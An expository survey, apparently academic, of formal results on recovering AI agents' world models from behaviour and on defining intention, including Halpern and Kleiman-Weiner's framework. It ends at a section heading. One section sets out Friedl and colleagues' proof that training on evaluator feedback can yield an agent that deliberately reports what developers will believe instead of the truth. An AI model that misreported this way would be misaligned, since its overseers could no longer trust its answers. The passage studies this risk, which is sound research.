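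The axioms of representation theorems require only that an agent's preferences be consistent with one another, so the theorems allow for false beliefs and do not show that the agent has learned anything about the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, note that an observer may be able to fit probabilities and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. Savage's theorem also requires a ranking of all actions, whereas a policy shows only which action the agent prefers most. Richens and colleagues add that most current AI systems violate the axioms.

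### Recovering a model from responses to interventions

Richens and Everitt take the opposite approach. They assume that the agent does well in the real world and ask what it must then know. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The agent makes one decision, and the observer knows its utility function and which variables make up the environment.
- No variable is both an effect of the decision and a cause of utility.
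- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment. Otherwise the agent could do well without knowing them.
- The observer has the agent's policy oracle for all local interventions and all random mixtures of them, including interventions that hide some of the agent's observations.

If the oracle is optimal, then in almost all such environments it determines every arrow and every probability among the variables that influence utility, directly or indirectly. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when one variable changes the spread of another but not its average, and only the average matters for utility.

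An invented example shows how the proof works. Anna decides whether to take an umbrella before she looks outside. Compared with leaving it at home, taking it gains her 4 if it rains and costs her 1 if it stays dry. An observer wants to know the probability p that a cloudy sky brings rain. He tells Anna that with probability q he will make the sky cloudy and let the weather take its course, and that otherwise he will keep the day dry. Her expected gain from taking the umbrella is

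q · (4p − (1 − p)) − (1 − q) = 5pq − 1.

Anna leaves the umbrella at home when q is small and takes it when q is large. She switches at q = 1/(5p), so if the observer sees her switch at 0.25, p must be 0.8.

The observer then makes the sky clear. Anna would now leave her umbrella at home, so he mixes this intervention with one that makes it rain. If she leaves the umbrella only when the clear sky has a probability of at least 8/9, a similar calculation shows that the probability of rain under a clear sky is 0.1. Since this differs from the 0.8 under a cloudy sky, clouds influence rain. Finally, he mixes ordinary weather with forced dry days. If Anna switches when ordinary weather has a probability of 4/9, the overall probability of rain is 0.45, which means that half of all days are cloudy. The observer has worked backwards from utility to rain and from rain to clouds without Anna reporting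 any probabilities.

If the agent is only nearly optimal, the observer recovers an approximate model. For small regret, the errors grow at most in proportion to the regret, and the observer may miss weak arrows. Richens and Everitt measured how the errors in the recovered models depended on the agent's regret in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. They also proved a converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to find a low-regret policy, whatever its utility function over the model's variables.

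This is a much stronger conclusion than "as if", because it concerns the real structure of the environment. But the theorem justifies ascribing a model only to agents whose beliefs are nearly true, so it does not apply to the suspicious referee, whose false model gives him high regret. It also shows only that the agent's policies contain the information in a causal model, not that the agent consults such a model when deciding.

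Friedl and colleagues use the theorem to work out when honesty and truthfulness coincide. Suppose the agent's observations always determine the true value of Y. As its regret falls, the probability it assigns to this value approaches 1. Once this probability exceeds one half, the agent's best guess is right, so its honest answers are exactly its truthful ones. This result doesn't apply to the weather reporter with a rain gauge, because a dry reading doesn't determine whether the sun shone, however capable the reporter is.

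### Decisions that change the world

The recommender's choice affects whether the user watches, whereas Anna's umbrella doesn't affect the weather. The 2024 theorem excludes tasks like the recommender's, which Richens and Everitt call "mediated". This is a serious restriction for a theory of intention, since intending an outcome normally requires a path from the decision through the outcome to utility.

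Richens and Everitt expected their theorem to extend to mediated tasks and said that restricting it to unmediated tasks mainly simplified the proofs. But the proof does need some changes. The observer learned Anna's probabilities by mixing in days on which he forced it to rain or stay dry. This worked because he knew what the umbrella was worth to her on those days. If he instead forces the recommender's user to watch, all content is equally good, so mixing in this intervention never changes the recommender's choice.

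Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version of the result for mediated tasks, such as those of a factory robot that moves around, uses tools and transforms products. They also provide an algorithm that recovers causal knowledge from optimal policy oracles, and demonstrate it in single-agent and multi-agent environments. This fills much of the gap, but Friedl and colleagues still exclude mediated tasks from their theorem on when honesty and truthfulness coincide.

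### Recovering a model from the pursuit of goals

Richens and colleagues' 2025 theorem covers imperfect agents whose actions change the world. Here the observer varies the agent's goal instead of the environment. The environment has finitely many states, and each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The agent always sees the current state, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

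Suppose an observer wants to know how often a lift comes when a robot presses the button. He gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left first and then have the lift come at most 70 times in 100 presses, or turn right first and then have the lift come more than 70 times. If the lift comes 80% of the time, a competent robot turns right, because the second option is far more likely to succeed. The observer then repeats the test with other numbers in place of 70. The robot starts turning left when the number reaches about 80, so the observer can infer that the lift comes about 80% of the time.

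Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can use such goals to estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, the error bound is about 0.07. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible (δ = 0.9) must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. For P = 0.5, its bound falls from 0.22 at depth 100 to 0.02 at depth 10,000. But for a rare event with P = 0.01, the bound at δ = 0.1 and n = 100 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about such events.

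To test the method, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantees for them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals.

The result does not extend to short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the state immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer cannot bound any transition probability from such an agent's behaviour, even if that behaviour is optimal. The agent only needs to rank its next moves, so it makes the same choice whether two moves succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Anna also made just one decision, but the observer could learn her probabilities because he varied the weather.

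Varying an agent's goals reveals less about its knowledge of causes than varying its environment does. If two features of a state always change together, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which influences the other. It needs to know this only if somebody might intervene on one of them.

The theorem concerns the real transition probabilities, so, as with the 2024 theorem, we can learn little from it about agents with false beliefs. But Richens and colleagues also describe a version for subjective models. It assumes that the agent's policy would nearly achieve the agent's goals if the agent's own model were right, rather than that the agent succeeds in the real world. The same procedure then recovers that model, with the same error bound. This version comes closest to providing a way to justify ascribing a subjective model that may be false, and it doesn't need Savage's axioms. But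 it assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, so it can be used to find out what an agent believes but not whether it has beliefs.

### Randomness and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never randomises and always sees the state of the environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops both assumptions but requires the failure rate to be below one half. The proof needs this limit because an agent that tosses a coin between "left" and "right" makes choices that reveal nothing, yet still has at least half the best possible chance of success.

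Cifuentes's theorem covers even an agent that cannot see anything, but it relies on goals that refer to the real states. The blind robot can turn left or right and then wander at random, pressing the button whenever it happens to be at the lift. It can achieve its goal without noticing, but to choose the right first turn it must know how often the lift comes. If the goals instead referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, the transition probabilities would not affect its best policy, so an observer could not recover them. Cifuentes also notes that the result might fail if the agent had to hurry, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

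In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) considers predictions about observations instead of about hidden states, and only requires the agent to do well on average. The agent bets on whether a given sequence of actions will lead to a given observation. If its average regret is low, it can only rarely choose the wrong side of a bet whose outcome is fairly predictable. It must also remember whatever matters for such bets. For example, suppose a barometer's current reading means rain if the pressure has been falling, and dry weather if it has been rising. A forecaster that doesn't distinguish these two histories will make the same bet in both cases, and lose one of them.

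But these bets reveal only whether the agent considers the observation more likely than not. Nayebi constructs two environments in which every optimal bet is the same although the probabilities differ. An honest best guess has the same limitation, since a forecaster says "sunny" whether it is 51% or 99% sure. To recover the probability, the observer can repeatedly offer the agent a choice between betting on the observation and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning, varying the ticket's chance each time. With K evenly spaced chances, the average squared error in the recovered probability is at most 1/(4K²) plus twice the average regret. An optimal agent has no regret, so with K = 10 the typical error is at most 0.05.

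Nayebi also proves that an agent can perform perfectly on tests like the robot's without its behaviour determining any counterfactuals. Suppose that half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may make no difference to anyone, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and stop everyone else from recovering. An agent can prescribe optimally without knowing which is true. These theorems therefore do not provide the equations that a setting-by-setting definition of intention needs.

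### Predicting an agent in a new environment

The theorems so far assume that an observer can see how the agent responds to many interventions or goals. In practice, developers may have watched a system in only one environment. Bellot and colleagues ask what developers can predict in that case. They assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its subjective model is right about the effects of each of its decisions in that environment. They also assume that the observer knows these effects.

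In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Let Y be 1 if the patient does well and Z be 1 if the patient's blood pressure is good, which it is for 40% of patients. The AI then treats patients who all take a second drug, which sets Z to 1. Bellot and colleagues give two models that make the same predictions about everything the AI has seen but different predictions about these patients.

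| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing well in the original environment, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Chance with the second drug, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance with the second drug, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The AI will choose treatment 1 for the new patients if it has learned the first model, and treatment 0 if it has learned the second. The observer cannot tell from its past behaviour which model it has learned, because the two differ only about how the 60% of patients with poor blood pressure would do if their blood pressure were good. Of all patients, 20% have good blood pressure and do well on treatment 0, and 40% have good blood pressure and do well on treatment 1. In the new environment, the AI may therefore expect any success rate from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0, and from 0.4 to 1 for treatment 1. These ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out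 either choice.

Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of comparison gives the exact limit for interventions that fix some variables. An observer can rule out a decision if and only if its highest possible value is below the lowest possible value of some other decision. The ranges of possible values are narrower when the new situation was already common. If 95% of patients had naturally good blood pressure, each range would be 0.05 wide. Bellot and colleagues also show that behaviour alone cannot reveal whether an agent considers its own decisions fair or harmful.

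### Different goals, same behaviour

The observer could work out Anna's beliefs because he knew what an umbrella was worth to her. If it instead gained her 9 when it rains, she would switch at q = 1/(10p), so a switch at 0.25 would mean that p is 0.4, not 0.8. The same behaviour can come from a strong belief and a mild dislike of getting wet, or from a weaker belief and a stronger dislike.

If the observer can force both rain and dry weather, he can find out how much Anna dislikes getting wet. When he forces rain with some probability and dry weather otherwise, she switches at a probability of 0.2 if the umbrella gains her 4 and at 0.1 if it gains her 9. But he must already know that she cares about rain. Perhaps she doesn't mind getting wet, but her mother phones on rainy days to ask whether she took her umbrella. As long as her mother always phones when it rains, and only then, the observer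 cannot tell whether Anna cares about the rain or the phone call.

Training covers a limited set of conditions, each an intervention on the environment. The training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every one of these conditions. Friedl and colleagues call this "goal-environment ambiguity". It is dangerous if, under some condition outside training, every policy that is optimal for one utility function does very badly by the other, because behaviour in training can't then be used to predict the failure.

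### Why feedback cannot guarantee honesty

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how to train an AI system to report what it knows, even about things its developers cannot observe. They called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge". Developers who don't know what the system believes can't directly reward honest answers, so a natural idea is to reward true answers instead. An agent that wants to give true answers does best by giving its best guess, which is the honest answer.

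Friedl and colleagues prove that this does not guarantee honesty. Suppose that developers train the weather reporter to say whether the sun shone, and that they judge its answers with a camera pointed at the sky. The argument has four premises:

1. The developers reward an answer if it matches their own best guess, which depends only on what they observe.
2. Under all training conditions, the developers' best guess is right. In the example, the camera works throughout training.
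3. Under some condition outside training, the developers would make a mistake that the agent could predict. One day, for example, snow covers the lens and the picture looks grey.
4. The training method is indifferent between agents that are optimal under all training conditions, so it may produce any of them.

An agent could have the goal of saying what is true or the goal of saying what the developers will think is true. By the second premise, the same answers are optimal for both goals throughout training, so the training environment is ambiguous between them. By the third premise, the optimal answers differ when snow covers the lens. An agent that pursues the second goal is optimal in training, so by the fourth premise training may produce it. On the snowy day, this agent infers from its thermometer that the sun is shining but says that it is not, because the developers will conclude this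 from the picture. The agent is dishonest by definition, since it doesn't report its best guess.

Including snowy days in training helps to remove the ambiguity only if the developers have another way to check the truth, such as a second camera. If they still judge by the original camera, they reward wrong answers. Friedl and colleagues prove that if evaluators make mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent is dishonest. Mistakes that look like random noise to the agent need not have this effect. The developers would need such a check for every condition under which they might otherwise misjudge the answer.

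The fourth premise is the easiest to question, because real training methods are unlikely to be indifferent between all optimal agents. They might favour honest agents, for example, if reporting one's own best guess is simpler than working out what somebody else will believe. The theorem shows only that good behaviour in training does not exclude dishonest agents, not that such agents are likely. It also leaves open methods that use more than behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on the system's internals, which would need probes that meet standards like those of Herrmann and Levinstein.

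Economists have ways to make people reveal what they privately know. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, everyone does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works only because the auctioneer hands over the object and the bidders' goals stay the same. But developers want a system that answers honestly even when no reward depends on its answer, so training has to give it the right goal.

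### Questions without a matching variable

The definition of honesty assumes that the agent's subjective model has a variable for whatever the question is about. But the weather reporter might have no variable for sunshine, only variables for cloud cover at different heights and for how much radiation reaches the ground. The probability Pr_A(Y = y | observations) is then undefined, so no answer about sunshine counts as honest or dishonest. Friedl and colleagues think this makes the problem hard to define, not just hard to solve.

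There is more than one way to define sunshine in terms of the reporter's variables. It might mean that enough radiation reaches the ground, or that no cloud covers the sun. These definitions agree on clear and heavily overcast days but may disagree in thin haze. If the reporter is trained only on clear and heavily overcast days, training doesn't determine which definition it will use, just as training may not determine its goal.

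The world-model theorems don't solve this problem, because the observer chooses the variables. Richens and Everitt assume that the observer knows which variables make up the environment, and Richens and colleagues assume that he can describe goals in terms of its states. He therefore recovers a model using his own variables. Another forecaster might think in terms of air pressure and humidity, never clouds, and still make all the same choices as Anna. The observer would then ascribe to both the belief that clouds bring rain.

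## Intention to affect a variable

A subjective model represents what an agent believes, but not what it is trying to achieve. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a utility function and define intention in terms of both. They start from the idea that an agent intends an effect of its action if it would have acted differently if the action had made no difference to that effect. This simple version fails when an agent has more than one motive, and much of the formal detail deals with such cases.

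### The version for influence diagrams

The approach goes back to *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015), which models how people judge trolley problems. Its influence diagram has nodes for the lever, whom the trolley hits, who dies, and the resulting utilities. Saving the five is worth 5 and killing the man on the side track is worth −1, so the bystander's optimal policy is to pull the lever.

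The definition starts from the "best foreseen outcome", which is the complete outcome with the highest product of utility and probability among those that might follow from the optimal policy. An intention is a smallest set of nodes, with the values they have in that outcome, whose removal from the diagram would change the optimal policy. Without the nodes for the five, the bystander would not pull the lever, because pulling it has a small cost and would bring no benefit. Without the nodes for the man on the side track, the bystander would still pull it. The bystander therefore intends to save the five but does not intend to kill the one.

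The product of utility and probability is generally a poor guide because it depends on the zero point of the utility scale, which is normally arbitrary. For example, if one outcome has utility −10 and probability 0.9, and another has utility −20 and probability 0.1, the products are −9 and −2. The second outcome has the higher product, so it counts as the best foreseen outcome even though it is both worse and less likely.

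It is also unclear what removing a node means. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) interprets it as preventing the node from taking its foreseen value. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead hold the node at that value whatever the agent does. The agent may choose differently in the two cases, because she can't get the outcome's benefit in the first and gets it without acting in the second. For example, someone who goes out to buy a pair of gloves would stay at home if the shop had no left gloves, but if she already had a left glove, she would still go to get the right one.

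### Epistemic states and intended actions

The 2018 definitions depend on the agent's epistemic state (Pr, K, u). K is a set of pairs (M, e), each consisting of a causal model M and a setting e. Pr is the agent's probability distribution over K before it acts, and u is its utility function. The expected utility of an action a, written EU(a), is the average utility of a over these pairs, weighted by Pr.

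An agent intended the action a itself if three conditions hold:

1. The agent did a.
2. The agent could have done something else.
3. EU(a) ≥ EU(a′) for every alternative a′.

Under the second condition, an epileptic does not intend to have a seizure. If someone acts with a gun to his head, whether he intends the outcome depends on whether the modeller counts refusing as an option. Under the third condition, the nervous driver who runs over his uncle did not intend to hit him, because he took the pedestrian for a stranger, whom he would rather not have hit.

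Accidents that benefit the agent are harder to classify. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber who can save himself by letting go of a rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. Letting go maximises his expected utility, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid classifying it as intended by arguing that he had no alternative at that moment. But the modeller must already have decided that it was an accident to leave the alternatives out of the model. The third condition also excludes some deliberate actions, such as a smoker lighting a cigarette while believing that it would be better not to.

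Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that real agents do not have complete probabilities and utilities, and that maximising expected utility may not be the right rule. They suggest trying sets of probabilities, or rules such as choosing the action with the best worst case.

### Which effects an agent intends

To define intended effects, let O be a set of variables and let REF(a) be the reference set, which contains the alternatives with which the modeller compares a. Write EU(a′, O ← a) for the expected utility of doing a′ while the variables in O still take the values that a would have given them in each setting. The agent intends to affect O by doing a if O is part of some set O⁺ that meets two conditions:

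1. EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, O⁺ ← a) for at least one a′ in REF(a).
2. For every set O⁻ that is strictly smaller than O⁺ and contained in it, EU(a) > EU(a′, O⁻ ← a) for all a′ in REF(a).

The first condition means that if the agent got the effects in O⁺ anyway, some alternative would be at least as good as a. The second means that no smaller part of O⁺ would satisfy the first condition, which excludes irrelevant effects.

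In the basic trolley problem, suppose that each death has a utility of −1. Pulling the lever is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth −5. If the five were safe anyway, doing nothing would be worth 0 and the bystander would not pull the lever, so the bystander intends to affect whether they live. If the man on the side track died anyway, doing nothing would be worth −6 and the bystander would still pull the lever, so the bystander does not intend to affect whether he lives. But if the man is about to blow up ten other people, his death gives the bystander a further reason to pull the lever, and the bystander also intends to affect whether he lives.

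The second condition also applies to the empty set, so the agent must strictly prefer a to everything in the reference set. Showing addictive content and matching the user's taste are equally good for the content recommender, so if the reference set for the addictive policy includes the matching policy, the recommender does not intend to affect whether the user watches, or anything else.

### A bomb with two victims

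Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use an example to show why the definition considers sets of variables. Louis (not the nervous driver) plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Each death is worth 50 to him, and going to jail is worth −200. If Rufus were going to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis might still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he might still plant it to kill Rufus. The simple version of the definition would then imply that he intends neither death.

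The result depends on how likely Louis is to go to jail, which the paper does not state. Suppose the bomb is certain to kill both, and Louis goes to jail with probability p if he plants it and otherwise stays free. Planting it is then worth 100 − 200p. The table shows what not planting it is worth if some of the deaths happen anyway. It also includes a version in which Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing.

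| Deaths that happen anyway | Not planting, if each death is worth 50 | Not planting, if only Rufus's death is worth anything |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus | 50 | 100 |
| Sibella | 50 | 0 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

In the version with two wanted deaths, Louis has no reason to plant if p is at least 0.5, because planting is then worth no more than 0. If p is below 0.25, planting is worth more than 50. He would still plant if one death were guaranteed even if he didn't plant, but not if both were, so the smallest sufficient set contains both deaths and he intends to affect each. If p is at least 0.25 but below 0.5, planting is worth more than 0 but at most 50. Guaranteeing either death is then enough to stop him, so each death is a sufficient set by itself, and he again intends to affect each. Going to jail never belongs to a smallest sufficient set, because guaranteeing it would only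 make not planting worse.

In the higher range, however, Louis does not intend to affect the two deaths as a pair, since the pair is no longer a smallest set. This conflicts with the principle logicians call agglomeration, that someone who intends A and intends B also intends "A and B". Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, adopt the principle for rational agents but concede that it is contentious, because it may push people towards one enormous compound intention. The failure of agglomeration here looks more like a by-product of the minimality condition than an insight about Louis. When p is 0.3, he is counting on both deaths because neither alone would be worth the risk, yet under the definition he does not intend to affect them as a pair.

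If only Rufus's death is worth anything, the result is the same for every p below 0.5. Guaranteeing Rufus's death makes not planting worth 100, which is enough to stop Louis from planting, while guaranteeing only Sibella's death changes nothing. The set with both deaths meets the first condition but is not minimal, so Sibella's death is a side effect. This result requires the second condition to cover all smaller sets, but Ashton's restatement covers only those that contain O. Under the restatement, Louis would intend to affect Sibella's fate, because guaranteeing her death alone would not stop him but guaranteeing both deaths would.

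The result is less intuitive when the two deaths have unequal value. Suppose Rufus's death is worth 80 to Louis and Sibella's is worth 20. If p is 0.05, planting the bomb is worth 90. Guaranteeing either death alone would not stop him, so he intends both. If p is 0.15, planting is worth 70. Guaranteeing Rufus's death would now stop him, but guaranteeing Sibella's would not, so he intends only to kill Rufus. A higher risk of jail has removed his intention to kill Sibella, although he wants her dead just as much. One can defend this by saying that her death has become a welcome bonus, since he would plant the bomb without it but not for it alone. But it is not obvious that intention, in the ordinary sense, depends so much on the risk of acting.

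The law does not excuse Louis for Sibella's death merely because it was a side effect. Ashton considers somebody who blows up his own plane for the insurance money and does not want the passengers to die. By the 2018 definition, the owner does not intend their deaths, and in English law he lacks direct intent too. But if death was virtually certain and he knew it, a jury may still find the intention needed for murder. Lawyers call this oblique intent. Ashton adds a definition under which a side effect is obliquely intended if its probability exceeds some threshold, either given the action or given that the action also achieves what the agent intends. The second condition covers a bomb with only a 1.5% chance of exploding, because the passengers are certain to die if the owner's plan works. Neither condition refers to the agent's utility.

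### The reference set

The 2015 version compared an action with all the others, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found can give the wrong result. For example, Daniel, a philanthropist, gains 1 for every school or clinic he supports and loses 1 for running any programme. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, for a net gain of 8, and programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, for a net gain of 6. Daniel chooses programme 1, and it seems clear that he intends to help both schools and clinics.

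| What Daniel achieves anyway | Value of doing nothing | Value of programme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6 |
| Support for 5 schools | 5 | 9 |
| Support for 4 clinics | 4 | 5 |
| Both | 9 | 8 |

If the reference set contains both alternatives, guaranteeing the schools is enough to remove Daniel's reason for choosing programme 1, because programme 2 would then be worth 9. Guaranteeing the clinics is not enough, so he intends to affect only the schools. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, both the schools and the clinics must be guaranteed to remove that reason, so he intends to affect both.

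In another example, a man chooses between two jobs that each pay $1,000. The money is worth 5 to him, and working subtracts 1. The job he takes also impresses his girlfriend, which is worth 3, while the other would please his parents, which is worth 2, so the jobs are worth 7 and 6 in total. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, because not working would be worth 8 if he got both outcomes anyway, but less than 7 if he got only one. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, because both jobs pay the same and the other job would be worth 9 if she were impressed anyway.

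An obvious objection is that the modeller can choose the reference set to get whatever intention seems right. In a third example, somebody can save George, save Tom and Jim but ruin his own new shoes, or do nothing. Each life is worth 10 to him, the shoes are worth 10.5, and any rescue subtracts 1. He saves George, for a total of 9, rather than Tom and Jim, for a total of 8.5. Compared with doing nothing, he intends only to save George. If the reference set also includes saving Tom and Jim, he intends to protect his shoes as well. Adding an alternative created an intention here, whereas adding programme 2 removed one. Both can happen because a larger reference set makes the first condition easier to meet, which can bring in new small sets that may stop larger sets from being minimal.

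Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that there are principled ways to choose the set. People often compare an action with a default, such as doing nothing or doing what others expect. The modeller can also add the action society regards as moral, which is why saving Tom and Jim belongs in the set. A small set also makes computation easier. They accept that people may still disagree about the right model.

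The job example suggests a better defence. "Why did he take that job?" can mean "Why did he take a job at all?" or "Why that one and not the other?", and the answers differ without contradicting each other. On this view, every statement about intention includes a contrast, and the reference set makes it explicit. This works well for explaining choices, but less well if a court wants to know only whether someone intended a harm.

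The reference set could instead depend on which options the agent considered, but this would not fix the philanthropist example. Khaitovich and Özgün take a similar approach in their logic of intention, where what an agent can intend depends on its decision problem, roughly the solutions it considers implementing. With this reference set, the man with the new shoes would intend to protect them only if he had considered saving Tom and Jim. But Daniel, the philanthropist, was choosing between programmes, so he surely considered programme 2, and including it gives the wrong result.

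The problem in Daniel's case comes from considering all the alternatives together. If the modeller instead compares the action with one alternative at a time, and counts an effect as intended if any comparison supports it, Daniel intends to help both schools and clinics. By the same procedure, the intended effects are on the money and the girlfriend in the job case, and on George and the shoes in the rescue case. The procedure still needs a limit on which alternatives to compare. Suppose that watering her plants is worth 1 to Alice, the money from robbing a bank is worth 10, and going to prison for the robbery is worth −50. If she would stay out of prison whatever she did, robbing the bank would be better than watering her plants. Including every possible action as an alternative would therefore imply that Alice waters her plants to stay out of prison.

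The charge is partly right, because some restriction is unavoidable. But the restriction need not be the modeller's free choice if there is a fact about which options the agent took seriously. An observer can often ask a person which options they considered, but needs other evidence for an AI system.

### Hitting and killing

The choice of variables also matters. In the looped version of the trolley problem, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five. The trolley will stop before reaching them only if it hits the man on the side track. Let H be 1 if it hits him, D be 1 if he dies, and S be 1 if it stops before reaching the five. The equations are H = 1 if the bystander pulls the lever and 0 otherwise, D = H, and S = H. If saving the five has utility 5, the man's death −1, and the act of pulling the lever −0.1, then pulling the lever has a total utility of 3.9 and doing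 nothing has 0.

If the trolley hit the man anyway, the five would be saved and doing nothing would be worth 4. The bystander therefore intends the trolley to hit the man. If the man died anyway but the trolley didn't hit him, doing nothing would be worth −1, so the bystander does not intend to kill him. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their influence diagram.

If the model omits H and sets S = D, the man's death stops the trolley. If he died anyway, doing nothing would be worth 4, so the bystander does intend to kill him, even though the events on the tracks are the same. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider this smaller model appropriate if the bystander cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

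Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, defends the same kind of dependence for causation. He holds that no choice of variables is uniquely right, and that a definition is better for turning a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model represents the world better. Intention at least has a natural standard, which is that the variables should be those the agent uses. But this standard favours people who make fine distinctions. In a case described by Philippa Foot, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the party trapped behind him has dynamite. It would be ridiculous for them to say that they wanted only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. Using separate variables for the explosion and the death does not solve this problem, which philosophers call the problem of closeness.

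But a model without separate variables would get other cases wrong. Khaitovich and Özgün describe a citizen who pays her taxes to stay out of trouble. She knows that her taxes are paid if and only if the monarch spends them on ceremonies, but she intends only to pay them. A causal model with two variables can represent this. She would not pay her taxes herself if they were paid anyway, but she would still pay if the ceremonies took place anyway and her taxes remained unpaid.

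Such comparisons require utilities for combinations that can never occur. Ashton asks whether the plane's owner would value an insurance payout without an explosion. If he would, he intends the payout, because he would not bomb the plane if the money came anyway. If he values the payout only when there has been an explosion, guaranteeing the payout alone would not stop him, but guaranteeing the explosion would, since the payout follows from it. He would then count as intending the explosion but not the payout, which is absurd. A modeller can avoid this by making utility depend only on the payout, but could not tell from the owner's ordinary choices whether that is right.

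### The student who studies for a job

A student decides whether to study. Studying itself has a utility of −1, but it leads to good grades, worth 10, which lead to a job, also worth 10. Studying therefore has a total utility of 19, and not studying has 0. Either benefit alone would be enough reason to study, so intuitively she intends to get both.

If she got the job anyway, not studying would be worth 10, so she would still study. If she got good grades anyway, the job would follow, and not studying would be worth 20. The grades alone are enough, so the set containing both the grades and the job is not minimal. The definition therefore implies that she does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit the example to Sander Beckers.

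The problem arises because the grades are both a means to the job and valuable in themselves. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, and assigning the value of 10 to it instead of to the grades. Not studying would then be worth only 10 if the student had either the accomplishment or the job anyway, but 20 if she had both. The accomplishment and the job therefore form a minimal set, and she intends both. She also still intends to get good grades, because having those anyway would also be enough by itself.

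The repair does not require a feeling such as the sense of accomplishment. A causal influence model can have a separate utility variable for each thing an agent values, so if the student simply values good grades, the variable for the utility of the grades can play the same part. This works only if the modeller keeps the utilities separate, because the job drops out again when a single variable represents total utility.

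### From variables to outcomes

Intending to affect a variable does not settle which value the agent intends it to have. Suppose that a surgeon removes part of a cancer patient's lung, which is the only hope of a cure, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but certainly did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define a further notion. An agent intends to bring about O = o by doing a if:

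1. The agent intends to affect O by doing a.
2. There is a pair (M, e) with positive probability in which a leads to O = o.
3. EU(O ← o) ≥ EU(O ← o*) for every other value o* that a might lead to, where EU(O ← o) is the expected utility when O is set to o.

The surgeon considers both death and a cure possible and prefers the cure, so the cure is the intended outcome. An outcome can be intended even if it does not happen. Ashton notes that this fits how the law punishes failed attempts. He and others have objected to the requirement that an intended outcome be the best one possible.

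Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the definition fits ordinary usage best when the action's effects are nearly certain. Under the definition, someone who buys a lottery ticket may intend to win $5,000,000, but we would normally say that he hopes to win it. Likewise, we would say that a doctor whose operation has a 30% chance of bringing complete remission hopes to cure the patient. They add that people who hope may have several good outcomes in mind, such as winning any prize over $10,000.

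Low probability does not fully explain the difference. Someone who shoots at an enemy from a great distance may expect to miss, but we would still say that he intends to kill. The law agrees, and Ward and colleagues cite Ashton's requirement that an unlikely result can be intended, since otherwise people could freely attempt crimes that were unlikely to succeed. The lottery may seem different because the buyer has no influence over the draw once he has his ticket. The definition does not represent this difference, because a ticket and a rifle both make a desired outcome possible.

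### The cost of checking for intention

Checking whether an agent intended an action is easy because it only requires comparing expected utilities. Checking whether the agent intended an outcome is harder because it requires finding a set O⁺ that works and showing that no smaller subset of it does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Problems in this class have the form "is there an x such that for all y …?", and computer scientists generally believe that the hardest of them are harder than any problem in the class NP. Deciding whether an action is part of the cause of an outcome has the same form and is known to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) proves similar results for a related notion of blame.

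In practice, the search may be manageable because an agent's utility usually depends on only a few outcomes. A set of 20 variables has over a million subsets, but only 1,350 non-empty subsets with at most three members. For any fixed limit k on the size of O⁺, search time grows only as a polynomial of degree k in the number of variables and actions.

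## Intention to cause a particular outcome

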